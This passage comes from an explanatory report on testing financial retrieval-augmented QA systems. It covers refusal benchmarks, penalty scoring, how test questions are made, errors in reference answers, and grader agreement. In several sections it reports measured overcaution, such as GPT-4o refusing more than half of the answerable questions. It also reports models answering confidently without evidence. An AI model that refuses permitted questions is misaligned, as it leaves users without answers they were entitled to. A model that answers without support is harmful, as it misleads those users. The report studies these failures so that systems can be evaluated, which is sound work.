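- **Incomplete:** the question reads like a search query, with words missing.
- **Out of domain:** the question avoids financial terms, for example by asking why a company "made more money" instead of why its revenue rose.
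- **Badly scanned:** the filing contains the kind of errors that scanning software makes, in up to 10% of its characters.

In the other two versions, the model should decline to answer because the prompt contains either no document or a filing unrelated to the question.

A model grader, Qwen2.5-72B, scores each reply from 1 to 6, and 4 or more is a pass. When there is no usable document, the model being tested has to identify the problem and not answer in order to pass. It gets a higher score if it also suggests what the user could do, such as uploading the right file.

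Robustness, R, is the share of the 220 cases in which the model passes all five answerable versions. Context Grounding, G, is the pass rate on the two unanswerable versions together. R can be lower than the pass rate on every individual version because a model can fail different cases on different versions. For example, Writer's own model, Palmyra-Fin, passed between 89% and 96% of cases on each of the five, but its R was 0.83.

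The combined score is

(1 + b²)RG / (b²G + R).

This is a weighted harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either part is low. A model that declines everything has R = 0 and therefore scores 0, even though its G is 1. The value of b sets the weights. With b = 1, R and G count equally, and with b = 0.5, G gets 80% of the weight. Kamble and colleagues used 0.5 because they wanted to put refusal first. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the calculation is

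1.25 × 0.90 × 0.59 / (0.25 × 0.59 + 0.90) = 0.63.

| Model | R | G | Combined, b = 1 | Combined, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| Palmyra-Fin | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

o3-mini was the most robust of the 24 models, but it failed to decline properly in 41% of the unanswerable cases. Palmyra-Fin's two scores are almost equal, so the choice of b hardly affects it.

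Palmyra-Fin came first in a test that its own maker designed. Its lead over Qwen2.5-32B, which scored 0.80, was tiny. The grader was one of the models tested and belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-32B. All 24 models date from early 2025 or before, so the ranking is only of historical interest.

Kamble and colleagues describe o3-mini's 41% as fabricated information, which is probably too strong, because a reply also fails under their rules if it admits that the document is missing and then offers general knowledge. Some users would find such a reply helpful, but it would be risky if they mistook the general answer for a fact about their company.

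R also counts refusing a misspelled question as the same failure as answering it wrongly. FailSafeQA therefore gives no separate rate for false refusal, though it does measure false acceptance.

Most models did worse when the document was missing than when it was irrelevant. o3-mini passed 51% of the cases with no document and 67% of those with an irrelevant one. Failures with missing documents matter less in practice, because ordinary software can detect an empty upload before the model runs. Requests to write something were harder still, and o3-mini properly declined only 27% of them.

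A model can answer well but decline badly, or do both badly. A version of Llama that DeepSeek trained on its own model's output scored 0.89 for robustness and 0.38 for grounding, while Microsoft's Phi-3-medium scored 0.63 and 0.30.

### Two models with opposite faults

A randomly chosen filing is easy to recognize as irrelevant. Real searches usually return passages on the right topic that lack the one fact the user needs. *K-FinHallu*, a Korean benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes such cases and also uses them to test models' free-form responses. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each replied to the same 404 questions. The published results imply that the passages contained evidence for 352 of the questions but not for the other 52.

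| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False refusals, out of 352 | 186 (53%) | 3 (1%) |
| False acceptances, out of 52 | 14 (27%) | 44 (85%) |
| Other errors | 14 | 21 |

GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions it could have answered, while Gemini answered most of those it should have declined. Refusal errors accounted for 247 of the two models' 282 errors, so a test with only answerable questions and a strict fact check would not have shown the main difference between them.

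GPT-4o made 214 errors in total and Gemini 68, but the comparison depends on the mix of questions. If each model's error rates stayed the same and half of the questions had no evidence, GPT-4o would make refusal errors on about 40% of questions and Gemini on about 43%. The two would be equal if roughly 47% of questions had no evidence. A bank whose document collection has many gaps could therefore reasonably prefer GPT-4o despite its higher error count in the original test, especially if a false acceptance would do the bank more harm than a false refusal.

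The count of 186 refusals may be somewhat too high because the researchers detected refusals by matching keywords. A reply that gave part of the answer and said the rest was missing could have counted as a refusal. Another model, GPT-5-mini, judged the other replies.

### Making wrong answers cost points

A tester who wants one number can include the cost of errors in it. If a correct answer earns one point, a refusal earns nothing and a wrong answer costs k points, a system that is right with probability p can expect

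p − k(1 − p)

points from answering. This is positive only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). With k = 1, answering pays when the system is more than 50% likely to be right. With k = 4 the threshold is 80%, and with k = 9 it is 90%. Ordinary accuracy is the case k = 0, where a guess can never lose points and a system has no reason to decline.

On FinanceBench, a penalty of one point would give GPT-4-Turbo +9 points and Llama 2 −75.

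*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes that test instructions state how confident a model must be before it answers. It pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, but the formula above gives a penalty of 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used the same scoring but did not tell the systems about it, to see how commercial products behave by default. They tested three products that search a customer's documents, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, on 1,000 general-knowledge questions, each asked three times. None were specifically about finance. All three products searched the same 1,000 web documents, one collected for each question.

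The test also included unanswerable questions, which the researchers call canaries. Testers can plant canaries deliberately, but these arose by accident. After building the collection, the team found that 18 of the documents did not contain the answer, and kept those questions to test refusal. A product loses k points for answering any of them, even correctly, because the answer must have come from the model's training and not from the documents.

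| Product | Accuracy | Declined although the collection had the answer | Answered a canary, out of 54 tries | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 4 | Score, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | About 2% | 12 (22%) | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Google (Gemini) | 96.8% | Under 1% | 53 (98%) | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | About 10% | 9 (17%) | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

When the products answered, they were right 97% to 98% of the time, so they differed mainly in when they declined to answer. Gemini had the highest accuracy but ranked last under the heaviest penalty. OpenAI's product ranked first under every penalty.

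All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclose this, published their records, and used graders from three model families that were not told which product had written each answer. Their product did not win, and it had one disadvantage: the prompts for the other two products explicitly told them to decline when the documents had no answer. Still, the canary rule affects their product's ranking. Gemini answered 33 of its 53 canary tries correctly, and the rule turned each of these from a gain of one point into a loss of k points. Without the rule, the published figures imply that Gemini would have stayed about 0.03 ahead of CustomGPT.ai even at k = 9.

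The rule is defensible for a product that promises to answer from the customer's documents. If a bank's fee schedule is missing from the collection, a model that answers from memory may quote an old fee. But with only 18 canaries, the results support little beyond a difference between Gemini and the other two products, since OpenAI's and CustomGPT.ai's differ by about one question.

The column on unnecessary refusals shows why testers need to say whether the evidence was in the retrieved passages or only in the collection. CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times when the collection held the answer. In 258 of those cases its search returned no sources, so the model was right to decline given what it had. To the user this is still a false refusal, but fixing it requires better search, not a model more willing to answer. By the usual definition, which is based only on the retrieved passages,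 at most 31 of the 289 were false refusals.

Penalty scoring also leaves the choice of k to the tester. An analyst who checks every figure against its source may accept k = 1, while a chatbot that tells customers about early repayment charges probably needs k = 9 or more. Publishing scores for several values of k, as Do Rosario and colleagues did, lets readers pick the one that fits their use.

### Declining for the right reason

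Missing information is only one reason to decline. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) starts with questions that models could answer, then changes the question or the passages so that a reliable answer is no longer possible. For example, the changed passages may give a company's revenue as both $10 million and $12 million, or the changed question may ask about a division that does not exist. The benchmark also includes milder changes that should not stop a competent model from answering, to identify models that decline too readily.

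The test covered more than 30 models, and a refusal counted only if the model also gave the right reason. With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet scored best, at 73.0%. With several documents, on questions from five fields including finance, DeepSeek-R1 scored best, at 47.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet fell to 36.1%. Both models were among the four that wrote and checked the test cases, which may have helped them. Some of the researchers work at Amazon, whose Nova models did not lead either test.

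These percentages understate how often the models declined when they should have, because many refusals gave the wrong reason. Models tended to say that information was missing even when the problem was something else, such as an ambiguous question. The reason matters to an analyst. If two filings disagree about a figure, she needs to compare them, but a reply that the figure is missing would lead her to search for another filing instead.

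In the single-document test, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it also refused more than 60% of the questions it could have answered. This fits its results in *K-FinHallu*. Models that made fewer false acceptances tended to make more false refusals. Giving Claude 4 Sonnet up to 4,096 tokens for extra reasoning improved its refusal accuracy by less than one percentage point. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

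When several documents contradicted one another, the models answered anyway in 44% of cases on average, compared with 12% when the contradiction was within a single document. Financial collections contain many conflicts between documents because companies restate earlier figures.

A false passage is a harder case. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on general questions. It replaced the correct answer in a passage with a plausible wrong one and counted only refusal as correct. Some methods in the study also had the model answer without passages, for comparison. Comparing the two answers may reveal a false date in history, but it seems unlikely to help with last quarter's revenue, which the model cannot know from training. In finance, it is probably fairer to attribute such errors to the document collection, as with the food company's outdated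 margin, than to count them as failures to refuse.

A model can also decline correctly by luck. *RealFin* (2026) gave models multiple-choice finance questions whose correct answer was "none of the above". Most models tended to pick another option, and some that chose correctly gave explanations that did not support their choice.

### Training a banking model to decline

*FinRAG-12B* describes a model that Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) trained to decline some questions. The model is based on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, and more than 40 financial institutions use it. Most of the researchers work or worked at Backbase or Kasisto, which make software for banks.

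The researchers collected 17,795 examples from real banking conversations. Each pairs a customer's question with passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer, and the model learns to reply "I don't know". The model kept inventing answers when it was trained on too few of these examples and declined answerable questions when it was trained on too many. The researchers tried shares from 10% to 30% of the training mix and chose 22%. Above 26%, the model answered far fewer of the answerable questions. The 17,795 examples are 18% of the full set of 98,648, so the 22% must refer to a smaller part of the data.

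Katerenchuk and colleagues tested their model, FinRAG-12B, on 258 questions from three institutions, each with five passages. The untrained Gemma declined 4.3% of the questions, FinRAG-12B declined 12.0%, and GPT-4.1 declined 20.2%. They conclude that Gemma declined too rarely and GPT-4.1 too often, and that FinRAG-12B found a balance.

A refusal rate doesn't show whether a model refuses often enough unless the number of unanswerable questions is known. The published results imply that there were at least 47, or 18% of the test, because one trial version declined 120 questions and 39% of those refusals were correct. FinRAG-12B declined only 31, so even if all those refusals were correct, it answered at least 16 questions that it should have declined. GPT-4.1 declined 52, which is closer to the number of unanswerable questions, although some of those refusals were probably wrong.

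The researchers also report how many refusals were correct for four trial versions, which differed in their training data. From these percentages it is possible to work out the counts:

| Training data | Refusals | Correct refusals | False refusals | False acceptances, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside data only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 47 |
| The company's own data only | 45 | 24 | 21 | 23 |
| Everything at once | 120 | 47 | 73 | 0 |
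| Outside data first, then the company's | 34 | 19 | 15 | 28 |

The team adopted the last version. A model grader rated its answers the best of the four, and it made fewer false refusals than the version trained only on the company's data. Training made the model refuse far more often, but it still answered most of the questions for which it had no evidence. It refused at most 19 of at least 47 such questions, or no more than about 40%.

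The paper's F1 score does not reflect this problem. It combines the share of given answers that are correct with the share of answerable questions that receive an answer. The version trained only on outside data had the highest F1 of the four, 0.972, although it answered every unanswerable question. If those answers had counted as wrong, its F1 would have been at most about 0.90, so the score apparently covers only the answerable questions. GPT-4.1's F1 of 0.900, compared with 0.936 for FinRAG-12B, is therefore decent evidence that GPT-4.1 made more false refusals, but it does not show which model made more false acceptances.

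### Replies that decline in part

Katerenchuk and colleagues count only "I don't know" and close variants as refusals, and acknowledge that this may miss hedged replies and partial refusals. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, points out that most benchmarks treat refusal as yes or no, and adds a separate category for hedged replies.

For the question about the food company, the search found the revenue figures but not the reasons for the growth. The best reply would be that revenue grew 20% to $480 million and that the documents do not explain why. This reply is partly an answer and partly a refusal, and both parts are right. A program that looks for refusal phrases might count it as a false refusal, because the passages contain the revenue. A grader that only checks whether the system gave an answer might instead count it as a false acceptance, because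 the reasons are missing from the passages.

*CLAIR-Fin* (2026) describes a system that decides whether to refuse separately for each claim. It checks every claim against the evidence, keeps those that pass with their citations, and replaces each of the others with a statement that the evidence is insufficient. The whole answer counts as a refusal only if no claim passes.

This suits the food company question, but it makes the refusal rate hard to interpret. A reply counts as answered whether it supports all six claims or supports one and declines the other five. A system could therefore have a very low refusal rate while declining most of what its users asked for. Counting refusals by claim would avoid this, provided the tester has marked which parts of each question the passages can answer.

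## Who writes the test questions, and does it matter?

Every test described so far needs questions, and most also need reference answers. A bank can have a language model write both from the bank's documents, which is quick and cheap. It can also pay experts to write them, collect questions that users have already asked, or fill templates with figures from filings. The choice affects how hard the test is, which systems score best and how often the reference answer is wrong.

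### From a document to a test question

OmniEval shows how the cheap method works, because Wang and colleagues published their prompts and had people check a sample of the results. They started with about 362,600 pieces of Chinese financial text from PDF documents, Wikipedia, official agencies' websites and other sources. GPT-4 proposed a list of financial topics, and the researchers cut it down to 16. They combined these topics with five kinds of question, which gives 80 combinations:

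- **Extractive:** the text states the answer directly.
- **Multi-hop:** the answer takes at least two steps of reasoning, or a calculation.
- **Contrast:** the question compares two things.
- **Long-form:** a good answer covers several aspects.
- **Conversational:** later questions make sense only after earlier ones.

The pipeline then had four steps:

1. GPT-4 picked the topic that best fitted a piece of text, or rejected the text as unrelated to finance.
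2. For each kind of question, GPT-4 wrote a question and an answer and copied out the passage that supports the answer. It could return nothing if the text was unsuitable.
3. GPT-4 inspected each item under a different prompt, and only items that passed went into the pool.
4. People rated a sample from the pool and corrected the items that they could fix.

The prompts ruled out some questions that real users ask. They barred GPT-4 from writing any question whose answer is "none" or "unable to answer", so the set cannot test refusal. The inspection prompt also rejected questions with the answer "yes", because GPT-4 rarely produced good questions with the answer "no" and a system could have scored well by always answering "yes". As a result, the set contains few yes-or-no questions, such as whether a fund charges an exit fee, which customers probably ask often.

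In the last step, annotators rated 910 items from 1 to 5:

| Rating | Meaning | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or 5 | Good | 518 | 57% |
| 3 | Faulty but fixable | 278 | 31% |
| 1 or 2 | Discard | 114 | 13% |

The annotators used a flow chart to check whether the topic was right, whether the question was of the intended kind and made sense on its own, whether the answer was correct and complete, and whether the passage supported it. If they found an error they could fix, they gave the item a 3 and corrected it. If the answer or passage was correct but incomplete, they gave the item a 4 and added the missing part. Only items that needed no changes got a 5, so the share that was ready to use was probably below 57%.

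All of these items had already passed GPT-4's own check. If the sample is typical, the uncorrected auto-generated test set contains about 1,000 questions that the annotators would have rejected and more than twice as many with fixable faults.

OmniEval has 7,919 auto-generated test items, 3,482 auto-generated training items and 1,756 human-annotated items. At most 796 of the human-annotated items can have come from the 910 that were rated, and Wang and colleagues do not explain where the others came from. Most of the 80 combinations have about 20 human-annotated questions, so annotators may have kept correcting items until each combination had enough.

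### The same systems on both sets

Wang and colleagues ran the same four models on both test sets, with the same search:

| Model | Accuracy, auto-generated | Accuracy, human-annotated | Hallucination, auto-generated | Hallucination, human-annotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.433 | 0.448 | 0.047 | 0.062 |
| Yi-34B | 0.340 | 0.337 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 0.410 | 0.423 | 0.063 | 0.075 |
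| Llama 3.1-70B | 0.440 | 0.443 | 0.079 | 0.113 |

The models rank in the same order by hallucination score on both sets, but Llama's score rose by 43%, from 0.079 to 0.113, while Yi's rose by 9%. A bank with a limit of 0.1 would have accepted Llama on one set and rejected it on the other.

Llama and Qwen swap first place on accuracy, but the swap means little. The gaps between them are 0.007 and 0.004, far too small to trust from a grader that matches people's labels 74.4% of the time. Llama also swaps ranks with one adjacent model on numerical accuracy and with another on completeness.

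The sets differ more in how much search helps. All four models did worse on the human-annotated questions than on the auto-generated ones when they had no documents, but three of the four did better on them with documents. Search raised Qwen's accuracy by 0.054 on the auto-generated set and 0.107 on the human-annotated one, and DeepSeek's by 0.051 and 0.093. One possible reason is that annotators discarded vague questions that a model can answer from general knowledge.

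The mix of questions may also explain part of the difference. The human-annotated set spreads its questions almost evenly over the combinations, while the mix in the auto-generated set depends on what the documents cover. Conversational questions make up 38% of the auto-generated set and 26% of the human-annotated one. For stock market questions, the shares are 13% and 6%.

These results suggest that a team can rank models on GPT-4's uncorrected questions and get nearly the same order as on corrected ones. They do not show that GPT-4's questions resemble those of bank customers or analysts, because GPT-4 wrote the questions in both sets. An annotator can correct a wrong answer, but this doesn't add the questions that GPT-4 left out.

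### Models that imitate customers

One way to make generated questions more realistic is to give the model a character to play. The Swiss bank UBS tried this for FinDoc-RAG, a benchmark built on 46 of its product descriptions, investment guides, legal policies and marketing brochures. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrote questions at nine levels, from those about a single fact in one document to those that combine information from several (Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues, 2025, *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents*). At one level, GPT-4o-mini played a young student, an elderly widow with limited means or a well-paid digital nomad, and asked what someone with no knowledge of banking might ask.

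Two annotators with financial expertise then checked up to 50 questions per level, so FinDoc-RAG belongs with OmniEval's corrected set rather than with tests that people wrote. They judged more than 80% of the answers correct at most levels, and the share of ambiguous questions ranged from 0% to 50%. One ambiguous question was "What is this 'infrastructure investment' that you are talking about?" A customer might well ask an adviser this, but the test question lacks the conversation that would make its meaning clear.

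The four systems tested all used GPT-4o-mini to write answers and differed in how they searched. Vector-RAG is an ordinary vector search. RAPTOR also searches summaries of related passages. GraphRAG builds a network of the people, products and other things named in the documents, and GFM-RAG uses a model trained on such networks to choose documents. The table combines some levels, weighting each by its number of questions:

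| System | All 632 questions | One fact from one document (383) | Imitated customers (49) | Hardest synthesis across documents (45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector-RAG | 69% | 74% | 65% | 47% |
| RAPTOR | 71% | 75% | 78% | 46% |
| GraphRAG | 54% | 69% | 21% | 15% |
| GFM-RAG | 70% | 74% | 80% | 24% |

The best system depends on who is asking. GFM-RAG was best on the customers' questions but correctly answered only half as many of the hardest synthesis questions as the ordinary vector search did. The overall scores don't show this because simple factual questions make up 61% of the test, a share the test's makers chose.

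GraphRAG's 21% on the customers' questions may be partly a scoring problem. GPT-4o-mini also graded the answers, and when Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues used its estimated probability that an answer matched the reference instead of its verdict, GraphRAG scored 0.86 on the same questions. One cross-document level has only four questions, so GFM-RAG's perfect score there is almost no evidence of how well it performs. The published headline score of 0.91 for factual extraction is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, where the best score on any factual level is 0.84. The nearest figure is RAPTOR's 0.917 on the four-question level.

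### Questions that people really asked

Testing whether generated questions can replace real ones requires ranking the same systems on both. *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) did this with four document collections, none of them about finance. Two were public sets based on Wikipedia. The other two came from the software company Pegasystems and contained real questions to its internal chatbots, with answers edited by an expert. GPT-4o wrote 100 questions for each collection from a sample of its documents.

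They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ. For every pair of systems, this measure checks whether both sets of questions put the same system ahead:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. OmniEval's two hallucination rankings of its four models are identical, so their τ is 1. Its two accuracy rankings order one of the six pairs of models differently, so their τ is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

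When the researchers kept the language model fixed and varied the search, for example by retrieving one, five or ten passages, the generated questions ranked the systems much as the human ones did. The average τ was 0.84 for one measure of word overlap and 0.67 for another. When they kept the search fixed and compared five language models, the two sets of questions produced widely different rankings, and τ was sometimes negative.

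Van Elburg and colleagues suggest two reasons. The generated questions were more specific than the real ones, which were often vague, so the two sets tested different skills. GPT-4o's reference answers may also have favored models with a similar style, and the five models included GPT-4o and its smaller version. The systems did consistently worse on the human questions. A single retrieved passage was usually enough to answer a generated question but often not a human one.

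The study is small, with about 100 questions per set and at most five systems in each comparison, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. It still casts doubt on using generated questions to choose a language model, which is probably the decision banks most want to base on a test. OmniEval's stable ranking of models does not contradict this, because both of its question sets have the same author.

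FinDER is the closest dataset in finance to a collection of real questions. Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) started with 7,000 queries from a service used by hedge fund analysts, portfolio managers and investment bankers, and kept 5,703, which cover 490 large US companies. One example is "Recent CAGR in MS trading revenue". To answer it, a system has to work out that MS is Morgan Stanley and that CAGR is the compound annual growth rate, then find the revenue figures for several years. According to a count made with GPT-4o-mini, 46% of the queries contain five or more specialist terms or abbreviations.

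To measure what this shorthand costs, Choi and colleagues had financial experts rewrite 500 of the queries as full, clear questions. They then scored the precision of four search methods, meaning roughly how much of the retrieved text was relevant, on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Search method | Original queries | Rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| mE5 | 17.5 | 21.0 |
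| GTE | 18.1 | 20.2 |
| E5-Mistral | 25.7 | 33.9 |

Every method did better on the rewritten questions, and the best one improved by almost a third. A test with only well-formed questions would therefore overstate how well the search works for analysts who type in shorthand. The ranking hardly changed (only the two middle methods swapped places), which fits what van Elburg and colleagues found about search.

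Real queries also differ in subject. Only 15% of those in FinDER need a calculation, compared with 66% of the FinanceBench questions that Islam and colleagues sorted by type. The other FinDER queries concern matters such as governance, legal disputes and business risks. A system that is excellent at calculating ratios could do well on FinanceBench and still disappoint the users of this service.

Choi and colleagues dropped from FinDER every query for which they found no evidence in the company's latest 10-K, which removed the questions that a good system should decline to answer. An investment bank analyst and a certified public accountant wrote the answers, OpenAI's o1 model put them into a uniform format, and the two experts then reviewed each other's work.

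This may have given the reference answers some of o1's style, the kind of bias van Elburg and colleagues suspect. Of the four models tested, o1 did score highest for correctness when given the right evidence, with 68.1, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close behind with 66.5. With ordinary search results, the published tables are inconsistent. Claude is last with 28.8 in one and first with 33.9 in the other.

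### Templates and commissioned questions

FinanceBench combines templates with questions that people wrote for the test. Islam and colleagues produced its 10,231 questions in three ways:

- **Standard questions (925):** analysts agreed on 25 questions that apply to most listed companies, such as whether the company paid a dividend in the last year, and answered them for 37 companies.
- **Company-specific questions (1,323):** annotators wrote new questions about one company and one report, an average of 36 for each of 37 companies.
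- **Template questions (7,983):** a program filled templates with figures from annual reports.

Some standard questions make no sense for some companies, such as a question about inventory for a software firm. The annotators kept these questions and wrote an explanation as the answer. For the company-specific questions, they were told to ask things that a real analyst would want to know and that need reasoning, not just copying. Islam and colleagues were wary of hard questions that nobody would ask at work.

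For the template questions, two annotators copied figures for up to 18 standard items, such as net income and total revenue, from financial statements for 2015 to 2022. The program then calculated further figures, such as the net profit margin, and varied the wording of the questions. Each annotator extracted just over 2,300 figures, which became 7,983 questions, so one copying error could affect several questions. The annotators skipped an item if no line in the statement clearly matched it. This keeps the reference answers clean but removes the ambiguous cases where a real system is most likely to choose the wrong line.

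Islam and colleagues recruited 20 annotators with a background in finance and screened them with a short test. Five left early because of quality problems, and the team discarded their work. A senior analyst checked 10% to 20% of each annotator's output every week, and the team reviewed about 10% of the human-written questions again at the end, so most questions probably never had a second reader.

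*Enhancing Financial Question Answering* (Miola, Spaccavento and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent benchmark that relies on a template alone. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo compiled the benchmark's 999 questions from the reports of 24 large European and US banks. Each question asks for one of ten indicators, such as total assets or the highest-quality capital that regulators require, for one bank in one year. Every answer is a single value from a report, with no calculation, so scoring needs little judgment.

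The questions are still not easy, because the reports average almost 200,000 words and a figure for 2022 may come from the 2023 report. Even when the search had found the right figure, one language model answered correctly only 44.6% of the time, and a model built for reasoning did so 79.0% of the time. Both models date from early 2025 or before.

Templates suit repetitive tasks, such as comparing capital figures across banks. But a system can learn the template, as the page scorer that Kobeissi and Langlais trained on FinanceBench may have done. A high score on questions with one fixed wording also doesn't show how the system would handle an analyst's shorthand.

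### Errors in the reference data

Reference answers can be wrong even when people help produce them. In July 2026, the Tesseract Academy audited the 150 public FinanceBench questions while building a program that flags wrong figures. Its *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) describes two faults in the released files.

The page numbers given for the evidence count from zero, so someone who opens the stated page in a PDF reader will look one page too early. This was true of all 187 evidence pages the auditors could locate. A program that made the same mistake would get the wrong page recall scores.

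The reference answers also differ between the dataset file and the files that contain the models' results. For 15 of the 51 questions whose answers are comparable numbers, the dataset file gives a percentage, such as 1.9%, and the results files give a decimal, such as 0.019. A program that compared answers with the results files would mark a correct "1.9%" as wrong, so a perfect system could lose marks on 10% of the 150 questions. This should not affect the scores that Islam and colleagues published, since people judged those answers.

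Both faults are record-keeping errors. Tesseract Academy compared the files with one another and with the PDFs but did not recalculate the answers from the filings, so the audit does not show how often the analysts misread a report.

Financial Touchstone, a set of 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports from around the world, provides better evidence on that. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) tested several models on the questions and reviewed every answer that the grader marked wrong. In 82 cases, the human reference answer was at fault. Of these reference answers, 67 were incomplete and 15 contained claims that the report did not support.

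The annotators' mistakes resemble those of the models. Companies often divide their business by product, region and type of customer, and an annotator may list only one of these divisions. Cash flow tables can run over two pages, so a keyword search finds only half. When asked for a company's key figures, some annotators went straight to the financial statements and missed the summary page of the figures the company considers most important.

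Spörer judged people by the same standard as the models and reports that they were right 82.8% of the time and made unsupported claims at a rate of 2.8%. These annotators worked full-time for weeks with no deadline pressure, so analysts in a hurry would probably do worse. If the people who wrote the 2,967 reference answers erred as often, about 510 of those answers would not have been right, yet the review changed only 82. Earlier checks may have caught some of the rest, but many errors may remain.

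The review method is also biased, because it covers only answers that the grader rejected. It finds reference errors that lowered a model's score, but if a model and an annotator make the same mistake, the answer passes and nobody reviews it. Each round of corrections therefore tends to raise the models' scores. Reviewing a random sample of all the questions would avoid this bias, but it takes more work to find the same number of errors.

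The models' answers scored 82% to 90% for faithfulness, while the published differences imply that the reference answers that Caillaut and colleagues distrust scored only 67% to 70%. The grader's bias against short answers probably explains part of the gap, but at least one reference answer was faulty. It gave a company's operating cash flow as $5,641 million, although the evidence supported another figure at least as well, so a system that correctly declined to choose would have lost the point.

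These doubts matter less if the errors are few, which a tester can check on a sample. For *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a benchmark of financial evidence in several languages, two financial experts reviewed about a tenth of the program-derived answers. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another. The corrections changed scores on the reviewed items by at most 1.4 percentage points. A change of that size would not alter a comparison between a weak system and a strong one, but it is larger than the gap between Llama and Qwen on either OmniEval set.

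## How much error do the grader and the sample size add?

Even if every reference answer were right, a published score would still contain error because the model grader misjudges some answers and the test covers only a sample of the questions users could ask. A larger test reduces the sampling error but not the grader's error.

### Checking a grader against people

To check a model grader, testers have people label a sample of answers without seeing the grader's verdicts, and then compare the two sets of labels. Here is an invented check of 100 answers:

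| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People accept | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| People reject | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Percentage agreement is the share of answers on which the two match, here 72 + 12 = 84%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that accepted everything would reach 80%. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

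κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Both sides accept 80% of the answers, so by chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them. This gives κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.50. Perfect agreement gives 1, and the grader that accepts everything gets 0. On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are substantial.

Kappa can be close to 0 despite high agreement when almost all the answers are of one kind. Suppose people reject two answers out of 100 and the grader also rejects two, but a different two. They agree on 96% of the answers, yet kappa is slightly below 0. For this reason *K-FinHallu* uses Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and gives 0.96 in this example. But that high score hides the grader's failure to catch either of the wrong answers. It is safer to report separately how often the grader rejects good answers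 and how often it accepts bad ones, which were 10% and 40% in the table above.

The model that checked *K-FinHallu*'s test material agreed with people at an AC1 of 0.96 on whether answers in the generated conversations were correct, but at 0.64 on whether planted hallucinations sounded natural. People agreed with one another at 0.96 and 0.77 on the same questions, so the model's lower agreement on naturalness is partly because naturalness is harder to judge.

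A useful test of any grader is whether it agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) had three annotators score each of 1,994 RAG answers, some of them about SEC filings and earnings calls. The average kappa between two people was 0.80. The best of the 54 models they tried as graders reached 0.81, while GPT-4o reached 0.73 and Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.53.

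Many studies report correlation instead, which can hide a consistent bias. A grader that always scores answers 0.3 points lower than people do correlates highly with them, even though its average score is too low.

### OmniEval's trained grader

Wang and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B, one of the weakest graders in Nvidia's test. Annotators scored 127 answers on five metrics: accuracy, completeness, hallucination, numerical accuracy and use of the retrieved documents. This gave 635 examples, which the researchers split 5:1:4 into training, validation and test sets. They trained the model with LoRA, which can work with few examples because it adjusts only a small number of added parameters.

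| Grader | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 62.0% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, untrained (the best untrained model) | 71.6% | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 74.4% | 0.65 |

Training clearly helped the small model, but its lead over the larger untrained one is much less certain. All the published agreement figures are multiples of 0.4%, which suggests a test set of 250 gradings. If so, the small model agreed with people on 186 of them and the larger one on 179, a difference of seven.

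The 74.4% figure also combines five metrics, with about 50 test gradings each. If hallucinations were as rare in this sample as in OmniEval's results, only two to four of the roughly 50 answers graded for hallucination contained one, which is too few to show how often the grader misses them.

### Other checks on financial answers

Researchers have since checked stronger graders on financial material. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) compared two graders on the answers of compressed finance models, and one of the researchers labeled 504 cases. *Towards a rigorous evaluation of RAG systems* (Martinon, Lorenzo de Brionne and colleagues, 2025) studied an assistant that an investment fund uses to examine companies before buying them. Its grader judged whether the cited sources supported each sentence. *Climate Finance Bench* (2025) graded RAG answers as correct, incomplete or incorrect, and *FinLFQA*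 (2025) compared GPT-4o with two annotators on 50 long answers about financial reports.

| Study | Grader | Match with people |
|---|---|---|
| *Damage Predicts Recovery* | DeepSeek | 91.4%, kappa 0.83 |
| *Damage Predicts Recovery* | Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.0% |
| *Climate Finance Bench* | Claude | Over 80% |
| Martinon and colleagues, sentences on finance | GPT-4o | 79%, kappa about 0.36 |
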